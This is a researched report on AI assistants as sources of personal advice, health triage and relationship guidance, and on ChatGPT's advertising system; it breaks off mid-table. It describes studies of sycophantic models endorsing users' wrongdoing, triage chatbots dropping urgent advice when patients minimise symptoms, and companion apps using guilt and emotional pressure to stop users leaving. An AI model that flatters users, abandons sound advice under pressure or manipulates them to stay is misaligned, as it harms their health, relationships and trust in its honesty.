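Researchers usually evaluate an assistant's personal advice by comparing it with advice from people, because they can't look up the right answer to a question such as whether to forgive a sister. Piers Howe and colleagues (2023) had 404 people compare ChatGPT's answers to questions about social dilemmas with those of professional advice columnists. The participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful.

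In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AI advice with replies that Reddit users had rated highly. They took 50 posts from a forum on self-discipline, along with the top-voted reply to each and another highly rated one, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer the same posts. The raters had experience of giving advice as teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches or human resources staff, and didn't know the source of each reply. They ranked both models' replies above the top-voted ones, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

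GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise a user more than the facts warrant. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise the human replies, and the revised versions ranked best overall. People's experience and a model's clear structure may therefore work better together than either alone.

This is only indirect evidence about relationships, because someone who asks whether to leave a husband is describing two people's behaviour, while someone who can't get up in the morning is mostly describing their own. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their "experts" may not technically be experts. All these comparisons measure how advice reads, not what happens to people who take it, so a kind, well-organised reply could score well even if it is wrong about a marriage.

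### What an assistant can't check

In all four domains, the assistant depends on what the user provides. A doctor can press on a painful abdomen, a financial adviser can ask for the statements, and a couples counsellor can hear from the other partner. Uploading photos, bank statements and lab results helps, but users choose what to upload, and the other partner's side of an argument is usually missing.

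Patients may also change their account partway through. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open medical model, with simulated patients. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in children. But they tended to back down when the patient minimised the symptoms, for instance by claiming that the bleeding had "basically stopped". A nurse might suspect that the patient was afraid of a wasted trip and insist on an examination.

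Developers can at least partly fix the problem. A version of the chatbot for Kenya initially held to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers changed its instructions and the software around the model, the versions built on ChatGPT and MedGemma held to it in all nine. These results need confirming with real patients, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better with the models than people did and predicted poorly who would struggle.

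Factually correct advice can still put someone in danger. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* discusses people whose partners use technology to control them. Changing a password is normally good security advice, but a violent partner who monitors the phone may notice and retaliate, and removing spyware may destroy evidence. The assistant needs to know who controls the device before it suggests anything, but a frightened user may not think to mention it.

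One remedy is for the assistant to ask more questions before it answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies with 163 people in total. Participants valued an assistant that asked for missing details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomised comparison, they rated this assistant more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary one. The ratings don't show that participants made better decisions, but asking questions addresses the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial.

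Even an assistant that asks questions normally has to wait for the user to return before it can follow up. A doctor who is unsure about a child's fever can ring the parents the next morning. A user whose condition has become much worse may be unable to return to the assistant, and its memory of earlier conversations helps only if they do.

### When the alternative is no professional

A fair test of an assistant is whether people do better with it than without it. A good professional is the wrong comparison for someone who can't get an appointment or afford an adviser, because that person could still benefit from an assistant that is worse than a doctor.

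For health, this argument applies to a substantial minority of users. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, found that 32% of adults had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year. As in the Pew survey, most wanted quick information. In a later report, KFF notes that 19% of these users, or about 6% of all US adults, gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. The share citing cost rises to 32% in households with incomes below $40,000, according to Medical Economics (2026). PBS also cites Gallup figures in which roughly 2 in 10 users had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider.

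For many users, then, the alternative to asking an assistant is waiting until next week to see a professional, and an assistant may help them decide whether to wait. But according to the policy organisation Texas 2036, only 58% of people who asked AI about physical health followed up with a doctor, and only 42% of those who asked about mental health did. The poll didn't cover the others' reasons for not doing so. Some presumably learned that they didn't need a doctor, while others may have needed one and had nobody to catch the assistant's mistake.

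The access argument is weaker for urgent symptoms than it may seem. The control group in the Oxford trial also had no professional to consult, and its members chose the right course of action about as often as participants given a chatbot. So the trial gives no evidence that the 2024 models helped someone at home with a severe headache more than a search engine would. That person may also have a better option than either. In England, for example, anyone can call the NHS's 111 line for free at any hour and speak to someone who will ask about their symptoms.

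The argument is stronger for financial advice. According to Blumberg, only about 40% of Americans have ever worked with a human financial adviser, and de Silva considers AI's advice better than what people get from friends, family or simple internet searches. Human advisers can also be expensive and have their own conflicts of interest. For self-discipline and similar everyday problems, people might otherwise turn to a forum, and raters preferred the models' replies to the forum's best ones.

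But the people who most need cheap advice may get worse advice than others. In the financial simulations, people with little financial knowledge got advice that left them with less wealth, partly because their prompts contained less information. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told Vereckey. Teaching everyone to write better prompts would be slow, so operators could instead design assistants to ask about savings, debts and job security before recommending anything, as a competent adviser would at a first meeting.

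## How commercial training can reward agreement and dependence

A woman who has quarrelled with her sister over a loan might ask an assistant whether she should apologise. The assistant could tell her that she has every right to be angry, or remind her that she promised to repay the money by June. She might give the first reply a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down, and the operator may use her ratings to train its next model. Training on ratings like these can make a model more sycophantic without anyone at the company intending it.

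### From ratings to agreeable replies

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company uses reinforcement learning to update the models behind ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

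Before launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they use the product. Users' reactions can therefore favor an agreeable model twice, first in training and again when the company decides whether to release it.

Training can turn users' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency for the model to agree. Suppose users choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A common training method converts such choices into scores, then trains the model to maximise its score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, full training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. A model that started with an even mix would give the agreeable reply 69% of the time if β were 0.5, and 98% of the time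 if β were 0.1. Real training includes other signals that favour frankness, so the result depends on how much weight the developer gives to each.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company said the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

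The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no figures for how much each contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all and thought OpenAI was doing so for the first time. But the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of training, so the update may have given them more weight rather than introduced them.

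OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers on the company's staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The underlying problem remained after OpenAI restored the old version. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI's leaders had received puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI has also acknowledged that personal advice was not a primary focus at the time, which may explain why nobody had tested that advice for flattery.

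### How often models take the user's side

The most detailed study of sycophantic advice so far is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

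| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit disputes in which readers blamed the person posting | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | No figure given | 47% |

Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For general advice, the gap was 48%. The paper's chart labels suggest that these gaps are in percentage points, which would put the models' endorsement rate for general advice at about 87%. If the 48% is a relative increase, the rate would be about 58%.

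*AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the example of someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a bin. A popular human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

The percentages make the models look more one-sided than they were. For general advice and harmful acts, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. For the typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice replies, so most replies took no clear side. Cheng and colleagues respond that people often read a neutral reply as approval. For the Reddit disputes, the human rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster. It is still striking that the models cleared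 51% of these posters.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour.

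The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined dispute. An agreeable reply made them feel 43% to 62% more in the right and 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers also analysed messages participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one.

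Participants rated the quality of the agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and, in the live experiment, were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair". The endorsement itself swayed participants, and its effect did not change significantly when the tone was warm or machine-like, or when they were told that a person had written the reply.

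However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Nobody knew who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, and being less willing to apologise might be a good outcome for someone with a controlling partner.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The experiment measured different outcomes from the *Science* study, but the result suggests that some of the effect in the *Science* study came from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite.

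### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested what happens when people keep returning for advice. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

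People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirming. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. The comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show that people would have been more satisfied without one.

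The researchers suggest that being understood so easily by a chatbot makes other people seem less understanding by comparison. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. So the woman with the loan might never discuss it with the friend who would have told her to pay.

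After 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% still wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that asked these users only which chatbot they preferred would have learned little about which gave the best advice.

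### Anthropic's measurements and retraining

The best figures for ordinary conversations come from Anthropic, which looked for sycophancy in the guidance conversations it had sampled in March and April 2026. It used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

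By these figures, relationships were the larger problem in absolute terms, accounting for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic conversations. Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The 9% is hard to compare with the 51% in the *Science* study because the 51% covers only disputes in which other people had blamed the user.

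Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The extra pushback can explain very little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice by itself, although Anthropic presents it as one reason. If pushback raises the chance of sycophancy by 9 percentage points, then 6 points more pushback would add only about half a point to the rate in relationship conversations. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in these conversations, users' one-sided accounts probably matter more.

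Models may also agree more readily with people who are upset, because someone who has just had a row is likely to write emphatically. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told O'Brien that models become more sycophantic the more emphatic the user is.

To reduce the problem, Anthropic identified typical ways users pressure Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios from them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for how it should behave. This replaces user approval as the standard, but the company wrote the new standard and a model applies it.

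Anthropic then stress-tested two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic gave each new model part of a conversation as though the model had written the earlier replies, which makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved in other areas of guidance.

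In one case, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the synthetic cases caused the improvement. Many things change between models, and the company did not train an otherwise identical model without those cases for comparison. The halved rate was measured in deliberately difficult conversations, so it doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship advice has fallen to 12.5%.

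### Advice that inflames emotions

OpenAI has apparently seen similar problems with ChatGPT. According to Faisal, the company's researchers warned in the leaked internal document that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions instead of resolving them. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that overly categorical advice can increase tensions. Neither Faisal nor Guyot says how often this happens, so the warning is better evidence that OpenAI knows about the problem than of how common it is.

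Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a related problem while preparing their five-day study of relationship advice. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. The researchers rewrote its instructions and checked that this had solved the problem before the main study. Users of a commercial assistant depend on its operator to look for such problems and correct them.

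### Heavy use and loneliness

People can become emotionally dependent on an assistant even if it is frank with them. Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied it in a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

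People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were growing lonelier may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

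The comparison between types of conversation is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the types at random. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. These differences faded among people who used it for longer. Confiding therefore doesn't seem to make people dependent, at least over four weeks. Most participants were not very dependent, with an average score of 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

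OpenAI was slow to act on the findings about heavy users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Their doubts about the study were reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is a simple precaution, and its main drawback for the company is that people might use the product less.

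### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

Some companion apps go further and try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of them. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something interesting still to come, and some described the companion physically holding the user back.

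In a further experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of these tactics. After a polite farewell, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed out of curiosity, not because they expected to enjoy it. Other tactics made people angry, and some wrote back to complain, which a company that measured only messages would count as engagement.

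These apps sell companionship, so the 37.4% figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT or Claude does this. General assistants can prolong a conversation more subtly, such as by ending every reply with another question. This can help when the assistant needs to know about a symptom, but it can also keep someone going over an argument at two in the morning.

### Whether subscriptions remove the incentive

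A subscription seems to give the operator less reason to keep people talking, because the subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes or ten hours, and long conversations cost the company more to run. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) describes Ayrin, a woman who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona. She was still paying $200 a month for her account when she had almost stopped using it, which made her an ideal customer on revenue alone.

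But most people eventually cancel a service they don't use or enjoy, so an operator that depends on renewals still wants users to like its replies. It also has to attract new subscribers, often from its free users. Companion apps give some indirect evidence of how much the source of revenue matters.

| App | Adverts | Paid extras | Goodbyes met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
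| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The two apps that used emotional pressure most often carried adverts, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five that used it. Replika and Character.ai had no adverts and used it in more than a quarter of their replies. Flourish, which never used it, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose goes beyond profit. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of revenue from that of design, but they show that an app without adverts can still put emotional pressure on its users.

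Sycophancy depends even less directly on how a company makes money. A charity that trained its model on thumbs-up ratings would also reward agreeable replies, because the bias comes from what users like. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to prolong conversations much more than the incentive to please users. Adverts give companies a further reason to do both, because each additional conversation can earn money.

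### Whether candour pays in the long run

Companies might correct the problem themselves, because flattery can hurt their business. Users who discover that an assistant praises everything will stop believing its praise. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. De Freitas and colleagues found that the manipulative goodbyes that kept people talking also made them more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others.

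This argument works best when users can find out that the advice was bad. A programmer whose code fails will quickly stop trusting an assistant that called it excellent. But the woman who never apologises to her sister may lose touch with her, blame her for it, and keep rating the assistant highly. Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot and consistently rated its conversations as more helpful than those of the other two versions.

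Making a model less sycophantic can also make it less appealing. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o only in being less sycophantic. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users publicly asked OpenAI to bring the older model back. Some of them may have missed its warmth more than its flattery.

Companies may not have to choose between warmth and candour. In the *Science* study, a warm tone did not make people more convinced that they were right, so an assistant could sound kind without endorsing what the user had done. Cinoo Lee, one of the study's researchers, suggested to O'Brien that an assistant could acknowledge the user's feelings and ask what the other person might be feeling. To find out whether users value such replies, an operator would have to ask them whether they liked the answer and, weeks later, how the quarrel turned out.

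## Advertising in and around personal conversations

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States who used the Free plan or Go, its low-cost subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised to label the adverts, separate them from the answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of adverts and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026).

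The programme grew quickly. In March, OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May, it opened a self-service Ads Manager and let advertisers pay per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By 31 August, adverts ran in more than 40 countries for tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, the programme had more than 100,000 advertisers and reached 89 countries. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI had signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places adverts across many websites, to fill unused space on ChatGPT.

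Advertising revenue was still small for a service of ChatGPT's size. At the end of August, OpenAI put it at an annual rate of $1 billion, or about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users, many of whom see no adverts. In January, Fortune (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected "low billions" from advertising in 2026. At the August rate, the last four months of the year would bring in only about $330 million. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to find more advertisers, more places to put adverts and better ways to match them to users.

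### How the system chooses an advert

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published an engineering post about ChatGPT's advertising system, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. The next day, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that the system finds adverts that might fit by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model trained for the purpose then interprets the chat and selects candidate adverts.

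Other components check whether each candidate advert is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. They also apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. An auction then determines the placement and price. In a final check, the system can drop an advert that it classifies as inappropriate or that arrives too late.

An advert can match something in the assistant's answer that the user never mentioned. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) gives a real example in which someone asked ChatGPT, "How can I build muscle?" and saw adverts for workout services, fitness equipment and meal delivery. ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and the meal company was promoting high-protein dishes.

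Advertisers can encourage such matches by writing "context hints", which describe in ordinary language what they offer, who might want it and when. Zhang and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's ranking system, so they tested hints on systems they set up themselves. Adding hints moved an advert up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places in lists of about ten. Some hints linked a product to a customer's problem, and others named groups of people or life events. A hint for meal kits is harmless, but a furniture shop could write one describing people who have just moved out after a separation. OpenAI does not guarantee that a hint will lead to a match, and its policy prohibits adverts in conversations about relationship distress.

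*Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describes ChatGPT's ad auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". The guide gives no formula, but in the usual version the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 per click and scores 0.8 for relevance, while a gym bids $5 and scores 0.4. The meal-kit company wins, 2.4 to 2.0, and pays $2.50 per click, because $2.50 multiplied by 0.8 equals the gym's 2.0.

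In February, OpenAI said that if several adverts competed, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. Its later FAQ for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors. A well-matched advert can therefore beat a higher bid, which makes information about users valuable to advertisers and to OpenAI. On its sales page, OpenAI tells advertisers that people "share richer context" in ChatGPT.

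In most campaigns, advertisers now bid per click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase. When an advertiser pays per click, OpenAI earns nothing from an advert that the user does not click, which makes the payment more like a commission.

### How separate the advert is from the answer

Each advert appears below ChatGPT's reply with the advertiser's name, a headline, a short description and usually a picture. The advertising system uses different models and code from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in one does not delay the other. ChatGPT has no access to the advert unless the user asks about it. According to EconoTimes, another model writes a neutral introduction to each advert. OpenAI bars advertisers from imitating ChatGPT's voice, so it would be worth testing whether readers mistake OpenAI's own introductions for advice.

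This separation is the most important of OpenAI's promises, because an advert below an honest answer is much less of a threat than a dishonest answer. In the Princeton experiments on sponsored books, putting sponsored products first in a chat made little difference, while telling the chatbot to promote them made a large difference.

The first audit of ChatGPT's adverts supports part of the promise. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and recorded 3,602 adverts in more than 127,000 conversations. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they found the adverts clearly separated from the text of the answers. That finding concerns only layout; to check whether advertising has affected the answers, an auditor would need to compare ChatGPT's replies with those of an otherwise identical model from a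 company with no advertisers, or see what OpenAI trains the model to do.

When personalised adverts are on, OpenAI may use ChatGPT's answers as well as the user's messages to choose them. In the muscle-building example, an answer that mentions protein makes an advert for a meal company relevant, while one that recommends more sleep may not. If OpenAI ever judged changes to the model partly by advertising revenue, it could end up favouring answers to which more adverts are relevant, even if nobody intended it. The company says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and no evidence described here contradicts that.

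In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) describes as agents that people can talk to after clicking an advert. The user has chosen to click and presumably knows that a business is paying. But these agents bring persuasion back into the conversation, because they can answer objections and adapt to what the user reveals, which an advert below the answer cannot do. According to the user FAQ, an advertiser contacted through an advert sees only the messages sent to it directly. A person used to confiding in ChatGPT may still tell the sponsor more than they would type into a shop's website.

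### What data the system uses

What OpenAI may use depends on the user's settings and plan.

| User's choice | What OpenAI can use to choose adverts |
|---|---|
| Personalised adverts on, with past chats and memory | The current chat, past chats, memories, how the user responds to adverts, general location and language |
| Personalised adverts off | The current chat, general location and language |
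| Temporary Chat | No adverts |
| Free plan without adverts | No adverts, but fewer messages and no access to some tools |
| Plus or Pro | No adverts |

Personalisation seems to be on by default where it is available, because OpenAI explains how to turn it off and shows the settings already enabled. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Turning personalisation off does not stop ChatGPT from using the current conversation to choose adverts. A user who wants to prevent that in a particular chat needs one of the last three options, of which Temporary Chat is the simplest.

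If someone deletes their advertising data, OpenAI stops using it to choose adverts and removes it from its servers within 30 days. This clears the history of adverts and the list of inferred topics, but not the chats. To stop a disclosure from influencing adverts, they would also need to turn off the use of past chats and memory, or delete the chat and any memory drawn from it.

### What advertisers receive

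OpenAI says it never gives advertisers users' chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. Its reports to advertisers cover views, clicks, spending and conversions, which are actions such as purchases that follow from an advert. This protection is probably better than many users expect.

However, a click can reveal something about the conversation, because advertisers can add tracking labels to the links in their adverts. Suppose a mattress company runs one campaign aimed at people with back pain and another aimed at couples moving in together, each with its own label. When a visitor arrives through the second link and enters her email address, the company can guess what she was discussing without seeing the chat. The guess may be wrong, since context hints do not have to match exactly.

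Advertisers also send information to OpenAI. Its Pixel, a piece of code on an advertiser's website, and its Conversions API, which lets advertisers send data directly, help it measure whether adverts led to sales. OpenAI also offers custom audiences, which on other platforms usually means that an advertiser uploads a list of customers to reach. In October, it announced more measurement tools and partnerships in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). These tools give OpenAI, which holds users' secrets, more information about what those users buy, without giving the secrets to advertisers.

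### Where OpenAI does not place adverts

OpenAI's current *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, separately restrict which conversations adverts may appear in and who may advertise.

OpenAI keeps ads out of some conversations, including those about weapons, graphic violence or gambling, mainly to protect advertisers. It keeps ads out of others because the user may be vulnerable. These include conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as exclusive attachment to it or using it in place of human support. They also include conversations about a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship. The list is thoughtful and covers much of what people would tell only a confidant. However, it omits ordinary trouble at work, such as a dispute with a manager, although work accounts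 for about a quarter of the guidance people seek from Claude.

The table compares these exclusions with the businesses that OpenAI may accept.

| Area | Conversations without adverts | Advertisers OpenAI may approve in the US | Adverts it bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend; significant mental distress | Hospitals, medical tests, health insurance, dental services, supplements, health apps and others | Unapproved products, risky procedures, products that prey on distress |
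| Money | Serious financial hardship | Credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, investments, financial planning and others | Credit repair, debt settlement and debt assistance |
| Law | Urgent legal jeopardy | Licensed lawyers | Legal services outside the US |
| Relationships | Relationship distress, loneliness, grief, coercion | No special category | Dating apps and adult companion apps |

Health and financial advertisers need case-by-case approval from OpenAI. Outside the United States, the company generally prohibits medical adverts and requires approval for financial ones.

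### How the health promise narrowed

In February, OpenAI said that adverts could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". By October, the user FAQ referred to "personal health", and the November policy refers to a sensitive health condition that affects the user or someone close to them. A question about which vitamins to take in winter is about health, so the February wording would have ruled out adverts near it. The November wording would probably allow them, including adverts from an approved supplement company.

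OpenAI did not break a permanent promise. It said from the start that it would "expand responsibly", as AdExchanger noted at the time. The original post listed independent answers, private conversations and meaningful user control as things that would always remain true, but it did not list avoiding health. Still, a user who remembered only the original exclusion would now be mistaken about what it covers.

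Accepting health advertisers also makes it harder to keep adverts out of sensitive conversations. A company that sells medical tests benefits most from reaching people who wonder whether something is wrong with them, and the system matches adverts to the conversation. Showing an advert after a question about a routine cholesterol test seems acceptable. But if the user adds that her father died of a heart attack at 50 and she has had chest pains, the conversation should become ineligible for adverts, and the classifier has to detect the change before the next advert appears.

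### Passing references and earlier conversations

Under its advertising policy, OpenAI considers whether a sensitive subject is central to a conversation and whether the user discloses a personal situation. A passing reference does not necessarily rule out adverts. A rule like this is hard to avoid, because a user who mentions a bad knee while planning a holiday would not be harmed by an advert for a hotel.

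Passing references can still matter. Suppose a user asks for a cheap laptop for her daughter's schoolwork and mentions that she will be late with the rent again. The laptop is the main subject, but the late rent suggests that a credit card advert could do harm. The policy doesn't settle whether her remark counts as serious financial hardship or as a passing reference.

OpenAI's rules on debt are also uneven. Four workshop participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026) considered an imaginary chatbot that used intimate disclosures to target adverts. They worried that it might show casino promotions to people with gambling problems or steer people in debt towards predatory loans. OpenAI has dealt with the crudest versions of this problem by barring adverts for gambling and many of the most notorious debt services. But its ban on adverts for "debt assistance" appears to cover reputable advisers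 as well as dishonest ones, while approved lenders can advertise personal loans. The man from the earlier example, whose working hours have been cut, could not see an advert for free debt advice, but he could see one for a consolidation loan if the system does not judge his hardship to be serious.

The placement rules cover the conversation in which an advert appears, but not whether a sensitive conversation can influence adverts in later ones. The user FAQ lists past chats and memory among the signals for personalised adverts and makes no exception for sensitive chats. OpenAI may have such an exception internally. If it doesn't, someone could discuss a divorce on Monday and see no adverts, then see an advert for a moving company on Thursday while asking for a soup recipe.

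### What a good classifier would still miss

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics. OpenAI's policy gives no error rates for this.

Suppose people have 1 million conversations with an assistant, and 60,000 of them are sensitive. A classifier blocks adverts in 95% of the sensitive conversations and wrongly blocks them in 1% of the others.

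| | Blocked from adverts | Open to adverts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
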